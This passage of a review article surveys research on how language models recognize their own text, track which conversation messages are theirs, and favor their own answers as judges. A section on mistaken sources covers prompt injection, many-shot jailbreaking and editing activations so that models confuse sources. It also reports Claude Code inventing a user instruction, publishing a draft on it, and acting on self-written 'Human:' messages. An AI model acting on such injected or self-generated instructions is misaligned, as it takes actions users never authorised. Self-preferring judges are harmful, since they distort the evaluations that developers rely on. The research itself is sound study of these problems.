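| Written as the dragon | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The dragon's gap to the writer is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on the pirate's text, and the pirate's is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the dragon's, so by this measure each should tend to deny the other's text. The dragon's gap to the Assistant is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3 on the pirate's text, and the pirate's is 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 on the dragon's, so by this measure the dragon should claim the pirate's text and the pirate should deny the dragon's. These gaps to the Assistant could arise if the pirate's oaths and archaic words suit a dragon better than they suit the Assistant, while the dragon's stately sentences suit the Assistant better than they suit a pirate.

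G. also tried other personas as the point of comparison, 23 candidates in all. The Assistant was among the three best candidates for seven of eight distinctive judges, more than any other persona. A candidate chosen at random would be in the top three for about one of the eight.

The Assistant was a poor point of comparison for judges that resemble it, ranking 15th to 22nd. This is partly because the gap is close to zero for every text when a judge's predictions nearly match the Assistant's. For the Assistant itself the gap is exactly zero, so the formula can't explain why the Assistant claimed the librarian's text and denied the pirate's. G. tested whether these judges compare themselves with the base model instead, which would make sense if the Assistant were just one of many characters that the base model can simulate. The base model ranked only 11th to 19th, with or without chat formatting.

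The Assistant could also be a good reference simply because its entropy on a text may mostly measure how far the text departs from plain modern prose. A pirate that claimed anything colorful would then appear to be comparing itself with the Assistant while using only a rough sense of style. G.'s evidence for the comparison consists of correlations with entropies that he obtained by running the model separately in each role, which doesn't show that the model makes the comparison when it judges. The individual cells are also noisy. If the model's answers were nearly all-or-nothing, a claim rate based on 30 summaries could be off by up to 0.18 in either direction.

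These results all come from one model, released in 2024, and newer models may keep their characters less separate. The blog post *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* describes informal trials in which two models continued the user's side of a chat. Qwen 3 32B wrote as a plausible user, while Gemma 4 31B typically repeated one word endlessly or switched to the Assistant's voice. If more intensive post-training weakens characters other than the Assistant, the same grid might look quite different for a newer model.

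### Claims as a likelihood-ratio test

In a part of the paper that he calls speculative, G. proposes that the model weighs two hypotheses about a text: that the character it is playing wrote it, or that the Assistant did. In the language of probability,

log odds of "Me" = log prior odds + Σ [log q(w | e) − log q(w | Assistant)],

where the sum runs over the tokens w of the text, and q(w | e) is the probability the model gives to w when it plays e. Each token that the character predicts better than the Assistant adds evidence for "Me". The earlier example of ten a's in a row used the same reasoning, with a stranger in the Assistant's place.

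G. also suggests why the Assistant would be the alternative. The system prompt specifies which character the model should play, so the model can compute that character's predictions. It can also return to the Assistant by undoing the prompt's change to its activations. It has no instruction to play the text's actual writer, so it can't easily compute the writer's predictions.

Two other studies offer some support. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the activations of three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, while they played 275 roles. The main direction along which the roles varied ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was almost at the reviewer and consultant end. Resemblance to the Assistant is therefore a major way in which characters differ in the models' activations.

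Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, broke down the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, into simpler features. In a middle layer, the Assistant shared 44 of the studied features with personas the model was playing, but only 7 with characters in stories it was writing. Amplifying certain features brought the Assistant back even after a persona had begun to reply. This fits G.'s idea that the Assistant remains accessible to a persona, but neither study tested authorship recognition. If G. is right, story characters should be less able than personas to use the Assistant as a reference, which researchers could test.

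The proposal has difficulty with the Assistant's own judgments. G. thinks the comparison in that case is between the Assistant and the persona that wrote the text. But by his own argument, the model can't easily compute the predictions of a writer it has not been told to play. If the Assistant can infer from a text that a pirate wrote it, the dragon should be able to do so too, and would not need the Assistant as a substitute for the pirate. The geometry doesn't settle the matter either, because one can describe every persona equally well as the Assistant plus a difference or as the pirate plus a difference.

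The entropy gap is also only an indirect measure of the likelihood ratio, which depends on the model's surprise at the actual words. If the Assistant assigns probability 0.95 to "the" and 0.05 to "ye", its entropy is only 0.2 nats, but its surprise is 3 nats when the word is "ye". When a confident prediction is wrong, the entropy gap misses the strongest evidence that someone else wrote the text.

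G. looked for signs of such inference in how surprise changes as the model reads. He had Llama answer a question about looking at the stars, in turn as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. He then measured the model's surprise at each answer under the original role prompt and under a generic assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high under the generic prompt, and the gap had narrowed by token 80. G. interprets this as the model moving from the Assistant hypothesis to the role. But any model gets better at predicting a voice as it reads more of it, and the experiment did not ask Llama who had written the text.

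The first-token surprise is also implausibly high, at 15 to 22 nats even under the matching prompt. A model that chose evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would average 11.8 nats, so a model can't typically be that surprised by tokens it drew itself. G. may have scored the first token incorrectly, which would also affect the later values because he averages from the first token onward.

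### Steering the tokens before the text

G. also tried to change the model's claims by steering. He used 20 of its own summaries (claim rate 0.85) and 20 human ones (claim rate 0.16). In the first 29 of the model's 80 layers, he added the main direction along which the activations varied with the entropy of the next prediction. The table shows how the claim rates changed with strong steering.

| Steered tokens | Towards low entropy | Towards high entropy |
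|---|---|---|
| All | About 0.99 for own and human summaries | About 0.05 for both |
| Only those before the summary | Human summaries rise to 0.71, own stay roughly the same | Claim rates fall |
| Only the summary itself | Own summaries fall to about 0.06, human ones stay low | Own summaries fall to about 0.06, human ones stay low |

The activations before the judged text had the strongest effect, which is odd because one would expect a judgment about a text to depend mainly on the activations at the text itself. G. found that a component that tracks a running average of entropy over the preceding context preserved about 90% of the direction's effect on its own. He suggests that the model builds up this average as it reads and uses it when it answers.

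Steering may instead change how ready the model is to say "Me" before it reads the summary. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that text in a prompt changes a model's beliefs by providing evidence, while steering changes their prior probability. In G.'s formula, steering would then change the prior odds, which is response bias. The rise in the claim rate for human summaries, from 0.16 to 0.71, fits this explanation, but the result for the model's own summaries fits less well. If each text behaves like the average, the same change in the prior should raise the rate for the model's own summaries from 0.85 to about 0.99, but G. reports little change.

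Steering only the summary, in either direction, made the model claim its own text less often. Perhaps any disturbance of these activations makes the text look less like the model's own. If so, this part of the experiment gives little evidence about which signal in a text the model uses.

No single measure in the activations predicted the claims well. The best predictor, a running average of surprise at layer 15, had a correlation with the claims of about 0.58 in absolute value over 100 summaries, accounting for a third of the variation. G. concludes that the model combines several partly redundant cues. He also found that the first 20 to 30 layers matter most, which suggests that the model relies more on its immediate reading of the text than on later processing of its meaning. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, a classifier could likewise tell a model's own summaries from human ones about equally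 well at any layer after the first.

But in the prefill experiment on the same Llama model, the directions for entropy and surprise did not affect the verdict. The model may therefore judge a text in a new conversation differently from a reply it has just given.

### Recognizing human authors

Llama 3.1 70B can also identify famous human authors from a few short excerpts. G. found signs that it does this in much the same way as it recognizes its own text, because the answers in both tasks emerged at the same layers and token positions. So the model might treat itself as one more author whose style it knows. But this evidence is weak, since two similar questions about authorship could produce answers in the same place even if the model recognized the authors differently.

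A model can be familiar with a human author without having seen a particular text by that author. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the reviewers behind 15,136 reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the models could not have memorized them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews. The researchers also asked it to rate its familiarity with each reviewer from 0 to 3, given only the name. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

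Knowing an author's subject explains only part of a model's ability to identify them. For 34 recent papers on language processing, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named one of the authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text.

Opus 5.5 was also better at imitating the authors it could recognize. Given only a username and the forum, it wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, then tried to name the user being imitated. Among the users it rated as familiar, it named the right one at least once for 45% of those it had recognized from their real comments and 4% of those it had not. This resembles Llama's tendency to claim text that it could have written, although an imitation counted as successful only if Opus itself recognized it.

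If models learn to recognize themselves in the same way, a new model should be poor at it, because its training data contain little of its own writing. The results for AI authors fit this prediction. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026, including its own. However, the prompt asked which model had written each text, not whether Opus 5.5 had written it. Llama's success with its own summaries probably depends on something other than reading about itself in pretraining, such as exposure to its own style in post-training or a comparison with its own predictions.

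## Knowing which messages in a conversation are one's own

In an ordinary chat, a model doesn't have to judge authorship from style, because the conversation records who wrote what. The software passes the conversation to the model as one long text, and a chat template puts a short header before each message to name the writer's role: Assistant for the model, User for the person, and System for the developer's instructions. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use these headers. The earlier experiments on summaries could not test this, because the researchers pasted the model's summaries into a user's message, where the header named the wrong author.

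### One text under three headers

The researchers put each of 150 short, neutral texts, such as a description of the entries on a ledger page, into three conversations: once as an Assistant message, once as a User message and once as a System message. A question from the user followed. Because the text was the same token for token, its style, quality and length could not explain any difference in the model's answers, which left only the header or the formatting that some templates add to the model's own messages.

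A drawback of this control is that the expected answer for an Assistant message is "you" even though the researchers wrote it. A model that knew its own style perfectly might reject such a message and fail the test. Li and colleagues reply that a deployed model's context is its only record of what it wrote. That is reasonable for an agent that has to keep track of its earlier steps, but the test measures a different ability from recognizing one's own writing by its style.

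### The mark and the ability to report it

Li and colleagues distinguish two levels. The self-index is a difference in the model's activations that marks a message as belonging to its own role. Self-reference is the ability to recognize such a message. At a given layer and token, they write the activations for a message in role r as

h(r) ≈ c + [r = Assistant] · u + ε(r).

Here c is the content, the bracket is 1 for an Assistant message and 0 otherwise, u is the self-index, and ε(r) covers everything else.

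Later layers read these activations through weighted sums, with weights w. Ignoring ε, moving the text from a User message to an Assistant message changes the sum by w · u. A model can report the last number in the message using weights for which w · u is zero, so its answer is the same under every header. To say who wrote the message, it needs weights for which w · u is not zero. A model can therefore fail to identify the writer either because it has no mark or because it doesn't use the one it has.

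To look for the mark, the researchers measured the distance D between the activations for the same text under two headers, and computed

R_A = D(User, System) / ½ [D(Assistant, User) + D(Assistant, System)].

If the User and System versions are 1 unit apart and the Assistant version is 4 units from each, R_A is 0.25, while the same ratio for the User role is 4/2.5 = 1.6. A layer carries the mark if the Assistant's ratio is the lowest of the three in at least 80% of 75 test texts. A model meets the criterion if any layer after the first third of its depth carries the mark. Of 25 open-weight models from 14 developers, 13 met it. The criterion is lenient, because one role always has the lowest ratio and a single layer is enough. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, all 64 layers carried the mark.

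The header also changed what the models predicted while reading, even when they were not asked about the text's source. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much predictions for the same text differed between headers. In the models that went on to recognize their own messages, the Assistant version differed from the others by a median of 5.1 times as much as the User and System versions differed from each other. The median ratio was 1.3 for models with only the mark and 0.46 for the rest.

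For small shifts, this divergence grows with the square of the distance between the activations, so the ratio should be about 1/R_A², or 16 in the example above. The ranking of the 25 models closely matched the formula's predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This is partly expected, because a model computes its predictions directly from the last-layer activations that the researchers used for R_A.

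### Seven models out of 25

The researchers then asked, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The options were "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system, in varying order. A model passed if its rate of answering "you" was at least 0.10 higher for Assistant messages than for either other kind of message. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for Assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. Seven models passed, two without written reasoning and five only with it.

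All seven were among the 13 with the mark. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004,

where C(n, 7) is the number of ways to choose seven models from n. The calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven are versions of Qwen3.8 and two are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Part of the result is also guaranteed. A model can't answer differently under two headers unless its activations differ somewhere, so the finding is only that the difference has to be large compared with the one between User and System.

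The results also depend on the cutoffs. Moonlight-16B-A3B did not meet the criterion for the mark at any layer, but its probability of "you" was 0.66 for Assistant messages and at most 0.59 for the others, and it was higher for Assistant messages in 136 of 150 texts. GLM-4.6V-Flash had the mark at every layer but failed by one percentage point: after reasoning, it answered "you" for 9% of its own messages and none of the others. Some of the six models that have the mark but did not pass may be biased against answering "you", a response bias that also complicates tests of style.

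Across 16 models, scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, did not predict the outcome (rank correlation 0.07). Total size was a better predictor (0.42), but there were clear exceptions. Two models with 9 billion parameters had the mark at every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion had it at no layer.

### The part played by the template

Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but lack the mark. Li and colleagues conjecture that the mark forms when developers train models as agents, because an agent has to distinguish its own records from everything else in its context.

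The study's own control suggests another explanation. Qwen3.8-27B's template inserts an empty reasoning block before the text of each earlier Assistant message, and the templates of the two older models don't. Leaving the block out reduced the number of layers with the mark from 64 to 9 and the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning switched on, the model still said "you" for 63% of its own messages. The header alone was therefore enough for some recognition, but without reasoning the model relied mostly on the extra formatting.

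The templates of all seven successful models add something before the text of an Assistant message. This formatting is not always essential. Hiding it from gpt-oss-20b lowered the rate at which it answered "you" only from 0.77 to 0.61, and gpt-oss-120b barely changed. Gemma-4-31B, whose template adds nothing, failed when the text opened the conversation but passed when the text answered a user's request, which is the usual order in conversations.

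### Replacing eight directions per layer

To find out whether the mark causes the answers, the researchers edited it in six models, one of which they ran both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the Assistant and User versions of a text differed most. To remove the mark, they ran the text as an Assistant message but changed its activations to match the User version along those directions only. To add the mark, they ran the text as a User message and matched it to the Assistant version along the same directions. The table shows how much of the gap in the rate of "you" answers each edit closed.

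| Model | "You" for Assistant message | "You" for User message | Gap closed by removal | Same, random directions | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 2% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 3% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | −6% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | −1% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | −2% | 9% |
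| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 21% | 103% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 36% | 126% |

Removal eliminated the claim in every case. Copying in the User version's values should have some effect, so the interesting part is that it took few directions and changed little else. The models still correctly gave the last number in the message, and the product of two unrelated numbers, at least 93% of the time.

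Installing the mark was less reliable. Even with the mark in place, GLM-5.3-Flash still denied writing nearly every User message. The evidence is weakest for EXAONE and MiMo, which seldom answered "you" at baseline and whose answers also changed with random directions.

This is more specific than steering Llama 3 8B, which made the model claim any text as its own. Here each edit replaces the model's values with those it computes for the same text under another header.

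### A game that depends on who spoke

The option "You (the AI assistant)" shares a word with the header, so a model might pass by matching the two. A number-guessing game avoids this problem because it never asks the model who wrote a message. A System message explains that a setter picks a secret number and a guesser tries to find it. In another message, the writer claims to be the setter, and the user then tells the model to take its turn. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the claim was in an Assistant message, since the model is then the setter, and guess a number if it was in a User message.

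Four models played the game well enough to test the edits. MiMo and EXAONE did not, because they acted as the setter almost regardless of who made the announcement. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of games in which the model acted as the setter fell by 53 or 36 percentage points after removal, depending on the wording of the rules, and rose by 56 or 72 after installation. For gpt-oss-120b, which passed the entry check under only one wording of the rules, removal switched the model's role in every game.

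When Qwen3.8-27B ran without reasoning, removing the eight directions eliminated its claims of authorship but did not affect its role in the game. The model must have relied on information outside those directions to track whose turn it was playing.

Thirteen of the 18 edits had some effect, while random directions changed the share of games in which a model acted as the setter by two points at most. This is better evidence than the result Li and colleagues stress, that no edit moved a model's role against their prediction. In the trial games before the edits, these models already acted as the setter every time after their own announcement and never after the user's, so removal could hardly raise the first figure and installation could hardly lower the second.

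A model could also play correctly by continuing the Assistant's part as it would any character's in a script, so the game shows only that the model keeps track of which part it is writing.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

Li and colleagues compare the self-index with corollary discharge, the signal by which animals mark sensations they cause themselves. Whitford and Ford (2026) explain in *A primer on corollary discharges* that the nervous system derives this signal from a command to move and sends it to the sensory areas, along with a prediction of what the movement will feel or sound like. When a cricket chirps, a single neuron dampens the cricket's hearing of its own song. When people talk, their auditory cortex responds less to their own speech than to a recording of it played back minutes later, or to speech that experimenters distort as they talk.

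The comparison with animals supports treating a model's internal marking of its own messages as separate from its ability to report which messages are its own. Corollary discharge is found across the animal kingdom, but few species have passed the mirror test. Similarly, more models mark their own messages internally than can report which ones are theirs.

The comparison between corollary discharge and the self-index doesn't support a common mechanism. The animal's signal comes from the act of producing a sound and depends on the actual result matching the expected one, so the animal responds differently to a recording or a distorted version of its voice. The self-index comes from a header written by software, and it appears even on text that the model neither produced nor predicted. In electric fish, the prediction is also learned and changes with the environment, according to *A History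 of Corollary Discharge*. Lindsey's prefill experiment is a closer parallel, because whether the model accepted a word as intended depended on its own activations before that word.

### When the source is mistaken

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model that reads it follows them as if the user had given them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that such attacks may never be fully preventable, because a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. Li and colleagues note that installing the mark lets someone make a model confuse sources on demand.

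Even so, marking the model's own messages would do little against this attack, because the document and the user are both outside the model and the mark only separates the model's messages from everything else. It could help against text that imitates the model's earlier replies, as in many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers didn't test documents or tool results, and their neutral texts don't include the case an attacker would exploit, where a text's style suggests one source and its header names another. *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) cites a finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds rather than by its labeled role.

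Models also mistake their own words for the user's. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to list the typos in a draft article. It listed five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy" and published the draft. When he asked about this, it said he had written the message. Young reports that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs, sent itself messages that began with "Human:" and acted on them. These anecdotes don't show whether the model misread the record or the surrounding program had recorded the message under the wrong role. If the program mislabeled the message, even a model that followed role labels perfectly would make the same mistake.

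Models find it harder to tell which words are their own in longer conversations. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models pairs of words. Sometimes the user supplied both words, and sometimes the model had to invent the second. When asked immediately where the second word came from, the models were right about every word of their own. When asked after 10 or 20 pairs, without feedback on their answers, they were right about 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's, a balanced accuracy of 57%. They were strongly biased towards crediting the user. Llama 3.3 70B did far better than the others, with a d′ of 2.0 after ten pairs. The experiment used the software's default context length, so some models may have lost the earliest pairs.

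There are no headers when models share internal memory instead of messages. Xu gave two copies of a model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed and reliability, and let one copy read the other's stored keys and values. When both memories occupied the same token positions, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B each reported the partner's priority as their own in 49% of answers, even though the partner's memory included the partner's name. Moving that memory in front of the model's own cut the rate to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. When the partner sent a signed text message instead, neither model made the mistake. Position evidently helps models tell sources apart. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) also reports that changing the position numbers of tokens made models better at distinguishing System from User text.

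Models can also miss errors in a text because they treat it as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error in someone else's text but miss the identical error in their own output. It measured this "blind spot" at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could mostly find their mistakes when prompted to look.

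## Judges that prefer their own answers

Developers need far more text graded than people can read, so they use language models for much of the grading. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score 2,000 answers for $77.81 and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Model judges also rank models on public leaderboards and produce preference data for training. In self-refinement, a model criticizes and rewrites its own drafts.

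A judge that favors its own answers would distort all of these uses. On a leaderboard, even a small bias would place the judge's own model above rivals of equal quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between neighbors in the top ten of a snapshot of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which a model judges answers to everyday requests. In training, a self-preferring judge would reward answers for resembling its own, so the new model would pick up the judge's habits whether or not people like them.

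Self-preference has three main explanations. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that a judge recognizes its own text and favors it for that reason. A judge may instead favor text that is easy for it to predict, as its own text often is, or its answers may be better. Only the first explanation requires the judge to identify who wrote the text.

### Answers that are easy to predict

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people had compared two models' answers to the same request. Eight of the models in the dataset then judged pairs that included their own answers. The researchers measured bias as

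bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the rival's answer | people prefer that one).

GPT-4 had the highest score. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer (42.4%), a difference of 0.520.

An unbiased judge can also get a score like this. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 95% of pairs, and that people and GPT-4 each misjudge 10% of pairs, independently and without favoring either answer. People would then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of pairs, close to the 88% in the data. GPT-4 would agree with them in 90% of those pairs, but in only 36% of the pairs where they preferred the rival's answer, because about two thirds of those preferences would be human errors. Its bias score would be 0.54 with no self-preference.

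To find the cause of the bias, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge preferred an answer with how often people did. Four of the six judges favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Those four were about equally likely to pick an answer of a given perplexity whether or not they had written it. Since all six judges had lower average perplexity on their own answers, the researchers concluded that self-preference is mostly a preference for familiar text.

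The test could not include GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, or GPT-3.5, because their perplexities were not available. Wataoka and colleagues added newer Llama models, which also favored predictable answers more than people did, but the dataset had no answers by those models, so it could not show whether they preferred their own. One example suggests another cause of GPT-4's bias. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own list, which opened by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings, while people preferred GPT-3.5's plain list. GPT-4 may have favored the answer that followed its own rules about what to say.

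If a judge's preference for its own answers depends on perplexity, it could prefer them without recognizing them as its own. In Llama 3 8B, perplexity barely predicted which texts the model labeled as its own.

### Answers that are better

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested the third explanation on math problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven judges, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. To see whether a preference was deserved, they looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

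Models that solved more tasks also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. But they also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between solving and judging accuracy. When Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer in the math pairs, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. Most of the strong models' self-preference was therefore legitimate.

When its own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, Qwen2.5 72B still picked its own in 86% of math pairs and 73% of MMLU pairs, compared with 55% and 52% over all pairs. Chen and colleagues call picking one's own wrong answer over a correct one "harmful self-preference". Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were more likely to pick it over the correct answer.

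This doesn't show that the judge favored the answer because it had written it. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may repeat it while judging. If it wrongly gets 42 both times, it will prefer any answer of 42, whoever wrote it.

### Swapping in another model's inferior answer

Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this in reruns of four earlier studies, including the ones by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. Let s(x, A, B) be the probability that the judge votes for answer A over answer B on task x. Write J for the judge's own answer and R for the rival's. An independent standard, such as the known solution or a vote among neutral models, decides which is better. The researchers split the votes into two averages:

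LSP = average of s(x, J, R) where the judge's answer is better

ILSP = average of s(x, J, R) where the rival's answer is better

The abbreviations stand for legitimate and illegitimate self-preference. If the judge's answer is better in a share Acc of the tasks, the judge's overall bias is

Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP).

The first term is the share of all votes that the judge gives to its own answers when they are worse, and the second is the share it gives to other answers when its own are better. With Acc = 0.6, LSP = 0.8 and ILSP = 0.4, the bias is 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04. The bias is small even though the judge gives its own answers 40% of the vote when they are worse.

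This could explain a disagreement about size. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that larger models show less self-preference, whereas Chen and colleagues found more harmful self-preference in stronger ones. *Beyond the Surface* measures overall bias by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with those of independent judges. A strong model gives few inferior answers, so its overall bias can be small even if it prefers its own answer whenever that answer is worse. The same study also found self-preference in base models. This hints that self-preference doesn't require recognition, since the Llama 3 8B base model failed the recognition tests.

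A high ILSP is not proof of bias, because the judge might pick inferior answers by anyone. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an answer K by another model that had lost to the same rival on the same task. They then computed

Δ(x) = s(x, J, R) − s(x, K, R).

They averaged over the models when several qualified. They tested whether the mean of Δ was above zero by dividing it by its standard error, as in a paired t-test. The table shows some of the results. The figures for other models' answers can be found by subtraction.

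| Judge and task | Vote for its own inferior answers | Vote for others' inferior answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |
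| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 |

On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers 37.6% of the vote, but it gave other models' inferior answers almost as much. Only 4.9 points depended on who had written the answer, though with 2,261 cases the difference is still statistically significant. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test that Mahbub and Feng had used to study recognition and preference, Qwen2.5 7B was less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models'. So was Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama 4 Scout still favored its own by 6.5 points.

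Roytburg and colleagues conclude that evaluator uncertainty, meaning a judge's general difficulty telling good answers from bad ones, accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. Their abstract instead describes this figure as the share of self-preference covered by the results that stay significant. The tables support the first interpretation. For Qwen2.5 7B on AlpacaEval, the relative drop is (37.6 − 4.9)/37.6 = 87.0%. These drops average 89.6% over the 50 rows that don't involve news summaries, and 93.5% when the four news rows are included.

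The average includes drops of more than 100%, such as 121.7% for Qwen2.5 7B on QuALITY. If every drop were capped at 100%, the average would be about 85%. The starting figure also counts every vote for the judge's own inferior answer as self-preference, so a judge that guessed at random would start at 50% and show a 100% drop. The percentage therefore mostly reflects how often these judges make mistakes, regardless of who wrote the answers.

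Some self-preference remained after the control. The difference was still significant in 28 of the 54 rows and zero or negative in 21. Larger judges tended to retain more of it. On MMLU, the difference for Qwen2.5 grew steadily from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

Some of the remaining preference could come from agreement, since a judge may agree with its own wrong answer but not with a different wrong answer. To check this, the researchers kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Llama 3.3 70B and the two largest Qwen models still favored their own answers by 8 to 13 points, averaged over math, code and MMLU. Those three judges must have responded to something other than the final answer, such as the reasoning or the wording. For the other eight judges, the difference was about zero or negative.

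The reanalysis undermines the evidence that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were biased towards their own news summaries. Both judges were far more likely to vote for a summary that GPT-5 had labelled inferior if another model wrote it than if it was their own. This doesn't show that they were biased against their own writing, because the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3 and Hermes 3 405B. These models are newer than GPT-4, and their summaries may have been closer in quality to the rival's. There were also only 59 to 173 cases per row. The reanalysis doesn't address the fine-tuning experiment, because Roytburg and colleagues did not retrain any model.

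### Judges that mark themselves down

Yang and colleagues tested 20 newer models on pairs of equally good answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They showed each judge the pairs in both orders and counted how often it picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge picked a designated answer both times when other models had written the two answers.

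Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three had scores near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference (0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers (0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229).

The baseline corrects for a judge's indecision, but it doesn't remove the judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each pair of other models' answers enters twice, with each answer designated once, so the baseline is always half the rate at which the judge chooses consistently. If LongCat prefers a certain kind of answer and also writes that way, the measure counts this as self-preference. A score near zero also doesn't always mean the judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001 because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders.

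Still, the negative scores matter for the recognition explanation. Sonnet 4.5 either didn't recognize its own answers or recognized them and didn't favor them.

### Judging choices instead of text

A model's own text differs from other text in style, predictability and quality, all of which could affect a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided most of these differences by having models judge selections of prewritten sentences. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked the 20 most useful of 200 sentences that described an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Each model did this 30 times, giving 300 sets. Nobody wrote a story from them, so only the choice of sentences could reveal which model had made a set.

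All ten models then rated every set three times, without being told its source. They gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, but −0.90 for the smaller of the two Qwen models.

Kimi's sets were also among the highest rated by nearly every other judge, so much of its gap reflects quality. To separate the two, the researchers fitted the model

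score = average + b · own + judge + chooser + set,

where "own" is 1 if the judge chose the set and 0 otherwise. The other terms account for strict or lenient judges, good or bad choosers, and repeated ratings of one set. The estimate of b was 0.181 with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06, when the researchers dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores.

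A judge that doesn't distinguish good sets from poor ones can falsely appear to prefer its own in this statistical model. If it picks poor sets, the model predicts that it will mark them down as the other judges do, so its failure to do so looks like favoritism. Chae and colleagues also kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them. The average effect was then no longer significant, but the effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so individual judges may still have favored or disfavored their own sets.

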